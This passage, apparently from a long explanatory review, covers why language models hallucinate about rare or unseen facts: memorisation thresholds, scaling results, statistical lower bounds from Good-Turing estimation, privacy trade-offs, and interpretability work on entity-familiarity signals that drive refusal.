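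Their explanation is that training gives a model's limited capacity to whatever most reduces its average prediction error. Learning a fact that makes up a tiny share of the text reduces that average very little, so the capacity goes to general patterns in the web text instead. This would explain why 3,000 exposures had so little effect here when 1,000 were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which had no web text to learn. A fact's share of the training text therefore matters, as well as the total number of times it appears.

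The required share fell as models grew, and the jump also appeared in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues even got a model to memorise more biographies by discarding some at random, so that the rest appeared more often. Forgetting and competition for space both predict that result, and both may contribute to it.

Frequent facts also help a model learn rare ones. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on similar biographies and saw three phases. A model first learned which answers were common overall, such as the usual birthplaces. Progress then stalled for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data, while the model developed the internal connections that carry information from a person's name to the answer. After the stall, it began to connect individuals with their own attributes.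 When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the stall disappeared.

The stall was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, presumably because the model could build those connections from a few familiar names. But it learned slowest about the people who appeared least often. The researchers had assigned the attributes at random, so those people's facts were otherwise no harder to learn than anyone else's. Rarity alone can therefore make models miss facts, although rare facts in real text may also be harder in other ways.

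*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that models get better at memorising with practice, even on random sequences. Rarer sequences generally needed fewer presentations to be memorised than common ones, probably because most of their presentations came later in training. They can still take longer to learn, because those presentations are further apart. Chang and colleagues saw no such improvement between OLMo checkpoints at 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training, perhaps because the improvement had already happened before the earlier checkpoint.

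Later training can also overwrite facts a model has learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final drop in accuracy but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

### Do larger models reach further into the tail?

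In 2022, making models larger looked unlikely to fix errors about rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues took the questions in Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on them against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line. They extended the line to estimate how many parameters a model would need to match people, or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵), while a later section gives more than one quintillion (10¹⁸). Larger models had also done little better than smaller ones on the least popular questions in PopQA.

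Current models are hundreds of times smaller than the lower figure, as far as their sizes are public, yet they recall many rare facts. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on facts from little-read Wikipedia pages. The questions differ from Kandpal and colleagues', so this doesn't directly test their straight-line extrapolation, but two larger studies suggest why it may have been too pessimistic.

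Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised overall accuracy by about 16 percentage points, but the gains differed greatly between tiers:

| Tier | 1 (best known) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (most obscure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
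| Points gained per tenfold increase in size | 7 | 14 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 2 |

Small models already answer most of the easiest questions, and even large open models can answer few of the hardest, so increasing model size helps most with the questions in between. Accuracy on each tier follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, and the steep part comes at a larger size for more obscure facts. The BLOOM models may have been on the shallow early part of such a curve for rare questions. If so, a straight line through their scores would overstate the size needed.

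This result comes partly from how the tiers were built. Li ranked six reference models, mostly by size, and assigned each question to a tier according to the first model in that ranking to answer it correctly, so facts that only large models know will seem to require a large model. The sixth tier, for example, consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 didn't. But other models also differ clearly on this tier. Without reasoning first, GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions correctly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 17%.

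Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured obscurity without using models' answers. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it matched a real publication and suited the topic. For 16 models between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best-fitting formula was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

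Here *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

According to the formula, a 70-billion-parameter model reaches a score of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 works, and a 405-billion-parameter model reaches it on topics with about 800. Larger models also recalled more obscure references. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

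The formula assumes that a larger model moves the same curve towards rarer topics, so it can't show whether size also changes the curve's shape. On any fixed set of questions, though, the slope should flatten as the threshold passes most of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02, against a median of 0.55 for all 38 models), because it did well on nearly every topic. But it still scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Larger models therefore seem to have the same problem, but on rarer topics.

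Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the school dropout topic would require about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below a quadrillion, but they come from extending a curve well beyond the models it was fitted to. A topic with 32 works also gives a model few correct references to choose from, so producing ten good ones is hard however well it has memorized them. Because a model can list the papers it has memorized best, the scores are weaker evidence of whether it could answer a question about a particular obscure paper.

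Better training methods do not seem to have made up for smaller model size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that scores for models of the same size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some newer models may know more than their scores suggest, because the test counts "I don't know" as a failure and some companies have made their models more cautious. Li attributes a fall in Claude Opus scores, from 74% for version 4.6 to 62% for version 4.8, mostly to refusals.

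More repetition might help models learn rare facts where better methods have not. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model with about one trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata if it trained on them for 100 passes. Kandpal and colleagues' very large figures therefore describe how large a model would have to be to learn the facts from their few mentions in ordinary web text, not how much space the facts take up.

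### Stored but not recalled

A model may also fail to produce a fact it has learned. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 7B could complete a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field with "mathematics", but when asked about his profession, it replied that the information was unclear. The researchers looked at what the model would have answered at each internal layer. The correct word typically ranked first at some layer in 78% of cases when the final answer was right, compared with 31% when it was wrong. Such failures were only weakly related to a subject's popularity.

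*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found a much stronger link in newer models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact, then asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually succeeded at either task. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts in the test.

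Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, so failure to store facts explains little of the gap in recall between the two groups. Of the roughly 40% of rare facts it couldn't recall, it had stored about six in seven. Storage failures matter more in smaller models. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version, though the larger model often couldn't recall facts it had stored.

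The test for storing a fact is easier than the test for knowing it. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. The passage, which averages about 116 words, may also contain clues that let the model infer the answer. An easy test shrinks the measured gap between rare and popular facts, so the study probably understates how much of the problem comes from storage.

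Reasoning provides some independent evidence that the models have stored these facts. When reasoning models wrote out their thoughts before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The answers were short facts that didn't need to be deduced, so reasoning probably helped the models remember them.

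In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps a model recall facts. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA still rose from 21% without reasoning to 26%, so the extra computation helped even when the text was meaningless. The benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

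Real reasoning helped more, because the model often recalled related facts on the way to the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of those facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. But when the model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false.

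Reasoning helps less with facts more obscure than anything on Wikipedia. Across 30 pairs of models in Li's study, it raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average. The gains were largest on the middle tiers of difficulty, and there were none on the hardest. Many of the hardest questions are about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, and models have probably never stored most of those facts. Failed recall therefore seems to explain many of the best models' errors about little-read Wikipedia pages, while missing knowledge explains more of their errors about even more obscure facts.

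Models could probably recall more of what they have stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models use their best reasoning by default for mathematics but not for recall. Telling them to think step by step improved their answers to factual questions, and reinforcement learning could train them to recall better.

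## What does statistical theory say about facts seen once or never?

Even a model that recalled every fact in its training text would lack the facts that the text leaves out. Statisticians can estimate how much is missing by counting the facts that appear exactly once. Under certain conditions, a base model must make false statements at about the same rate.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

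The count comes from the Good-Turing estimate, which originated with Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 30 of them are of species seen only once. The estimated chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

To see why, pick one of the 1,000 sightings at random and pretend it came last. It would have been a new species at that point only if none of the other 999 sightings was of the same species, which is true of exactly 30 sightings. In symbols, if species *i* has probability $p_i$ at each sighting and the birdwatcher records *N* sightings, then

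$$\text{expected share seen once} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}, \qquad \text{expected chance of a new species} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

The chance that the next observation will be new is called the missing mass. On average, the estimate differs from it by at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of observations. The estimate works however common or rare the species are. Under the guarantee that OpenAI uses, a million observations put the estimate within 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% probability.

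In training text, mentions of facts, such as people's birthdays, take the place of sightings. The singleton rate is the share of mentions whose fact appears nowhere else in the text. It estimates the probability that the next mention from the same source would give a birthday that is not in the text. Because the rate is a share of mentions rather than people, it can be low even when most people appear only once. If 800 of 1,000 mentions are about ten celebrities and the other 200 are each about a different private person, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 200 of the 210 people appear only once.

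### From missing facts to false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used this estimate to find a minimum rate of hallucination. Their theory covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It excludes facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger.

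They assumed ideal conditions in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. They also assumed that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths and that the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20%. About a fifth of any new text from the same source would then state facts that the training text lacks. A model that predicts such text well must give unseen statements about a fifth of its total probability. But it can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false. When the model generates text, about a fifth of its statements will therefore be false. With at least 99% probability,

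$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when the training text is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Kalai and Vempala suggest imagining that half of all posts about lunches appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it described.

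Calibration here concerns how often a model produces a statement, not how confident it is in an answer. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a probability of one in a million each also have an average probability of one in a million in the source of the training text. This is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would meet it, although nearly everything it wrote would be false.

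### Adding questions and "I don't know"

People usually ask chatbots questions, and a model can reply that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to cover both, using what they call the Arbitrary Facts model:

- A prompt *c*, such as a request for someone's birthday, appears with probability μ(*c*).
- Each prompt has a fixed set of possible answers. Chance makes one of them correct, with equal probability for each answer and independently of every other prompt.
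- The source of the training text gives the correct answer with probability α(*c*) and "I don't know" otherwise. It never gives a wrong answer.

However a developer trains a model on *N* examples from this source, the result satisfies the following bound with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate when prompts appear as often as they do in the training source. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that receive an actual answer exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt *c*, and the bound uses the prompt with the fewest. The third term accounts for chance variation in which examples the training data includes, and ln is the natural logarithm. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration.

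A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The table shows the bound for a singleton rate of 0.20.

| Training examples (*N*) | Third term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | −2.22 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.19 − δ |

With a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 19% of birthday prompts wrong. With 1,000 examples, this lower bound is far below zero, so it gives no information. It first rises above zero at about 330,000 examples, even if δ is zero. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the real error rate will probably be higher.

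The 20% figure is only an illustration. Kalai and colleagues expect the singleton rate to be close to zero for the capitals of countries, which appear often in text. It could be much higher for dates in obituaries published only once, or for details in the minutes of town meetings.

Including "I don't know" in the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers abstain, but writers don't abstain on the questions that the model can't answer. An obituary writer knows when the person was born and so gives a date. A model that imitates obituaries will also give a date, whether or not it has seen the right one.

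When a calibrated base model can't answer a question, it should therefore guess about as often as its training text answers questions of that kind. This fits LLaMA-65B, the base model that almost never declined to answer Sun and colleagues' questions.

### Why the bound holds

Kalai and colleagues derive the bound from a simpler task, deciding whether a given response is valid. Imagine a test in which half the examples come from the source of the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If *K* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, the model accepts a response when it gives that response a probability above 1/*K*, and otherwise rejects it. For birthdays, the cutoff is 1/364. The model's error rate when generating answers is then at least about twice its error rate on the test:

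$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

$|V_c|$ is the number of valid responses to a prompt. For a birthday there are two, the correct date and "I don't know."

A model can fail the test by accepting a wrong date, which it does only if it gives that date a probability of more than 1/364. Wrong answers make up half the test's examples, so each wrong date for that prompt comes up with a probability of only 1/728. The model therefore generates that date more than twice as often as it wrongly accepts it on the test.

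The model can also fail on the test by rejecting a valid response. Suppose 20% of the source's responses fall below the cutoff. These add 10 percentage points to the model's error rate on the test, since valid responses are the other half of the examples. About 20% of a calibrated model's own responses must also fall below the cutoff. At most two valid responses to each prompt can fall there, each with a probability of at most 1/364, so nearly all of that 20% must be wrong. The term δ is the difference between the model's and the source's shares of responses above the cutoff.

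For a birthday that never appeared in training, the model can do no better on the test than a coin flip. Since the correct date had no influence on the model, OpenAI's proof can treat it as if it were picked at random after training. The model's expected error rate on that prompt is then one half, whatever it accepts or rejects. Doubling this gives an error rate of about one on the prompts in the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates how large that mass is.

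Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it adjusts a model to predict better. If a model's responses fell above the cutoff more often than the source's did, scaling down the probability of all those responses by the same factor would improve its predictions. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

### What the bound leaves unexplained

The bound can easily be mistaken for a claim that models get singleton facts wrong. The unavoidable errors are about facts that never appeared, and singletons only serve to estimate how many of those there are. Kalai and colleagues make this clear by describing a training method that almost reaches the bound. It memorizes every answer in the training data, including those it sees only once. For a prompt whose answer it has not seen, it says "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random.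 The resulting model is perfectly calibrated, and with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \le \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.20 and a billion examples, this is just under 0.20. The lowest error rate a perfectly calibrated model can achieve is therefore between 19% and 20%. A model that achieves this rate makes no errors on birthdays it has seen.

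Real models, by contrast, often fail on facts they have seen dozens or even hundreds of times, as the experiments with invented biographies showed. The theorem doesn't explain these errors, because such facts aren't singletons. More passes over the same text may help a model memorize it, but they don't reduce the missing mass.

Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which is also puzzling because these references should have a low singleton rate. Even an obscure paper usually appears on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. Kalai and colleagues add that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

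The link between generating answers and judging them covers errors of this kind, because a model can fail the validity test for any reason. For example, a trigram model chooses each word based only on the two before it. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind," because the word "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however often they appear in its training data. For a large modern model, nobody can calculate the error rate so easily, and the theory doesn't predict how many exposures a fact needs.

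The bound also depends on the facts being arbitrary, so it doesn't apply to guessable ones, such as which country a river is in.

Finally, a model can fall below the bound by abstaining. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated.

In the birthday case, suppose the source always gives a date, and a model gives the correct date whenever it has seen it and otherwise abstains. All of the model's responses are above the cutoff. The source's answers about unseen birthdays are below it, because the model gives those dates no probability. So δ equals the missing mass, about 0.20, and the bound falls to zero. But this model predicts the source less well, since it rules out a fifth of what the source would write next. Pretraining therefore discourages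 this behavior, and developers have to add it in some other way.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons relate to hallucination in small models. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. Each model then generated another 10,000 records. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

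A hallucination rate of half the singleton rate can still be consistent with the theory, because the theory's lower bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But the experiment doesn't show that missing facts caused the false records. A bigram model can't remember a whole record, so it may join the start of one true record to the end of another. When the total number of examples is fixed, more repetition also means fewer different records to mix up, which could by itself reduce the number of false records.

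Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The singleton rate of the training sets ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. When the rate was lower, the models again made fewer false statements, and they also learned faster.

The researchers also miscalibrated models on purpose by repeating a small part of the training data. They used a training set with a singleton rate of about 28%. Late in training, they showed T5-Small a random 5% of the examples ten times each, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while early repetition reduced their hallucination by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models.

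These reductions apply to biographies the models wrote freely. When the researchers asked T5-Small for a particular person's details, its error rate dipped slightly after the repetition and then settled near its earlier level. Without the repetition, the error rate kept falling slowly. Repetition probably makes a model write more often about people whose details it has learned well, which doesn't help a user who asks about someone obscure.

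Kalai and colleagues say this study largely corroborates their theory. The study supports the direction of the relationship the theory predicts, but Miao and Kearns chose not to test the inequality because the effect's size varied widely between models and datasets. The study is also not fully independent, since its listed reviewers were Kalai and Vempala.

### Giving up calibration

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, a miscalibrated model might be able to avoid it. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this works only if the model also stops making new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training text. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, everything in the training text is true, so a model can't hallucinate without innovating. The reverse is also true with high probability. If at most *K* statements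 are true and |*U*| plausible statements are missing from the training text, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\gamma\,|U|}\right)$$

for any γ between *K*/|*U*| and 1. Suppose *K*/|*U*| is one in a million. With 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the probability that the model gives to new statements then goes to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated.

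Without a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakened as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The new bound rules this out because it does not depend on the amount of data. However, when Das and Srivastava restate it in terms of missing mass, they have to divide the missing mass by *K* + 1, so that version guarantees almost nothing if millions of statements are true.

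The close match between innovation and hallucination depends on assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real models make many new statements that are true, such as correct sums they have never seen. Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But the judges decided only whether each generated text could be a review, not whether it was true.

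### When a model can't learn from single examples

To make a model less likely to reveal personal details, some developers use differential privacy, which limits how far each training example can change the model and adds random noise. A number called the privacy budget sets how strict the protection is, and lower budgets are stricter. Under a strict budget, the model turns out almost the same whether or not its training data included a particular example. The argument about birthdays that never appeared should therefore apply almost as well to birthdays that appeared once.

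Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private training increases hallucination. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and graded the articles with an automated version of Min and colleagues' method. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, was pretrained with a strict privacy budget of 2. Its closest ordinary counterpart is Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B is a larger ordinary model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma.

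| Share of statements with support | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI | 43% | 52% | 49% |
| Articles on science | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Randomly chosen articles | 22% | 27% | 29% |

The private model didn't just leave out what it had failed to learn. A larger share of what it wrote was unsupported.

Private training also shows that miscalibration doesn't always reduce hallucination. Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, more of it lowers the minimum possible error rate, but the actual rate depends on which statements gain probability. In a bigram experiment modeled on Miao and Kearns's, Ramesh and colleagues found that repeating some true statements reduced hallucination modestly and unevenly. Adding privacy noise increased it steadily, because the noise moved probability towards combinations the model had never seen.

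They also measured how often a fact must appear before a privately trained model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes through a dataset of invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without privacy protection, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. With a privacy budget of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so it gives only a rough idea of how many repetitions a model needs under looser budgets.

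## How does a model treat names it barely knows or has never seen?

A model that has learned nothing about a person can still finish a sentence about them. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, and it completed the sentence with "Pickleball." The model knew nothing about Batkin, but a sentence that begins this way almost always ends with a sport, so some sport is the most probable continuation.

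When the researchers asked the same model about Batkin's sport in a chat, it responded with an apology for finding no clear record of him. Post-training had trained it to decline. But a model must distinguish between the two names before it answers if it declines to name Batkin's sport and still names Michael Jordan's. Researchers have found such a difference inside several models and changed the models' answers by altering it.

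### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be present more or less strongly, and some directions correspond to recognisable concepts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to find these directions. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as the sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands.

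They tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. In all four categories, one direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, the "known" direction was active on the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" one was active on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Llama 3.1 8B had similar directions.

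To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the activations while the model worked, a technique called steering:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here *x* is the model's activations at one token, *d* is the direction and α sets the strength. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it made the model invent details about a non-existent player named Wilson Brown. Altering the model's weights so it could no longer produce the "unknown" direction lowered refusals much more. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

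Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

The "unknown" direction also interferes with recall. Some of a model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, fetch facts from the position of the name. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction made them attend less to famous names too.

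Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, looked for the same kind of signal in twelve newer models from four families. The test set had 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of popularity, and 240 invented names. A simple classifier used each model's activations at the end of the question, before the answer began. In the largest model of each family, it ranked a random real name above a random invented one 86% to 93% of the time. A classifier given only the spelling did so 79% of the time, so part of the signal may reflect how natural a name looks.

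Three of those four models (Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B) never used this information to decline, giving 1,600 answers each without a refusal. Only Gemma-4-12B refused, in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about cities. A model that recognises an unfamiliar name therefore still needs post-training to link that recognition to refusal. In Gemma-4-12B, the link seems to depend on the type of question as well as on what the model knows.

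In Gemma-4-12B, steering the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for 42 well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the refusal rate for 84 obscure or invented athletes from 73% to zero, a much larger drop than in Gemma 2 2B. The model then wrote fluent biographies of these athletes. Steering in random directions at the same strength garbled the text and never produced a refusal.

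This shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that it normally does. Brzezinka applied the change throughout the answer, whereas a natural familiarity signal would act mainly when the model reads the name. Brzezinka also tested the change on the same athletes used to find the direction.

### How a familiar name can switch off refusal

A signal that recognises names can't by itself tell whether the model knows the particular fact a user wants. Anthropic's researchers proposed that some hallucinations result from this mismatch. They traced how internal features (directions with an identifiable meaning) influenced one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and described a sequence of this kind:

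1. A question in chat format activates "can't answer" features by default, which push the model to decline.
2. If the name is familiar, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features.
3. The model fails to find the fact, because it never learned it or can't recall it.
4. With nothing left to make it decline, the model gives the most plausible answer it can produce.

In one example, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

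The evidence for the steps varies:

| Part of the account | What happened when researchers changed the signal | Models |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar name leads to refusal | Strengthening the "unfamiliar" signal caused refusals, even about famous people | Gemma 2 2B and Gemma-4-12B, with weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| | Strengthening it did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
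| A familiar name suppresses refusal | Strengthening the "familiar" signal produced invented answers about unknown names | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-4-12B, with a slight effect in Gemma 2 2B |
| Familiarity caused a hallucination that arose without steering | Weakening the "familiar" signal led to a refusal | Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the Karpathy example |
| The model lacked the requested fact | No test; the researchers inferred it from the wrong answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

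The evidence for the complete sequence therefore comes from one example in one model. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a small independent test that found no default refusal in a base model, which is consistent with post-training creating the refusal. Boosting features that were active for Michael Jordan made "basketball" the top answer for Michael Batkin, with a probability of 12.5%. But those features may have carried information about basketball, so the result isn't clear evidence about familiarity.

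If the account is right, the riskiest names are those a model has seen often enough to recognise but knows little about. It would decline more often when a name is completely unknown. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 fit this prediction, guessing less readily in the tail than in the head, but Llama 2-70B did the opposite, so the pattern isn't general. Brzezinka's results can't settle the matter, because only Gemma-4-12B refused, and its familiarity signal hardly varied with popularity among real names.

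Models also carry signals about whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong, but they may answer anyway. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that a chat version of Gemma had answered instead of refusing. They found a direction in the model's activations that was more active before a random wrong answer than before a random correct one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the same direction was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause investigators had yet to determine.

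### Some facts are easier to invent

A model is also more likely to answer a question about an unknown name if the type of fact makes a plausible answer easy to produce. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented people, companies, stars and landmarks, using 15 relations and 200 subjects for each. One model placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States.

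For some relations, a single formula can convert a model's representation of almost any subject into something close to its representation of the answer:

$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

Here *s* is the representation of the subject, ô is the predicted representation of the answer, and the matrix $W_r$ and vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject of relation *r*. Lu and colleagues fitted the formula on real examples, then used held-out examples to measure how much closer it brought the subject's representation to the answer's. The formula works well for a landmark's country (0.94 on their scale) and less well for a company's chief executive (0.62).

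The better a relation fitted the formula, the more often models answered questions about invented subjects instead of refusing. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84 in the four models, and 0.58 in a model with 123 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues suggest that the formula gives a model an answer of the right type even for a subject it has never seen. Relations that fitted better also had more accurate answers for real subjects, so the structure that helps a model learn facts may also contribute to hallucination.

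The evidence is only correlational. Questions about countries also have fewer possible answers than questions about chief executives, which alone might encourage guessing. Lu and colleagues found that simple measures of how concentrated the answers were didn't explain the whole relationship, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

### A large test with invented names

Invented names make hallucination easy to measure, because any specific information about something that doesn't exist is false. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are entities such as festivals, elections and battles.

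They made the terms by joining parts of real words and putting the result into a real phrase. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, they combined a common pattern, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word or phrase, such as "Wagner". They then used infini-gram to search for each name, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded every name they found. Some of the remaining names could still exist, since the search finds only exact matches and the corpus ends in 2023.

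Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response abstained, which included telling the user that the thing does not exist. To check these judgments, four people judged 120 responses, and Gemini agreed with the group at least as well as individual people did. No answer about an invented name can be correct, so the error rate and the conditional hallucination rate are the same, and the test measures only a model's tendency to guess.

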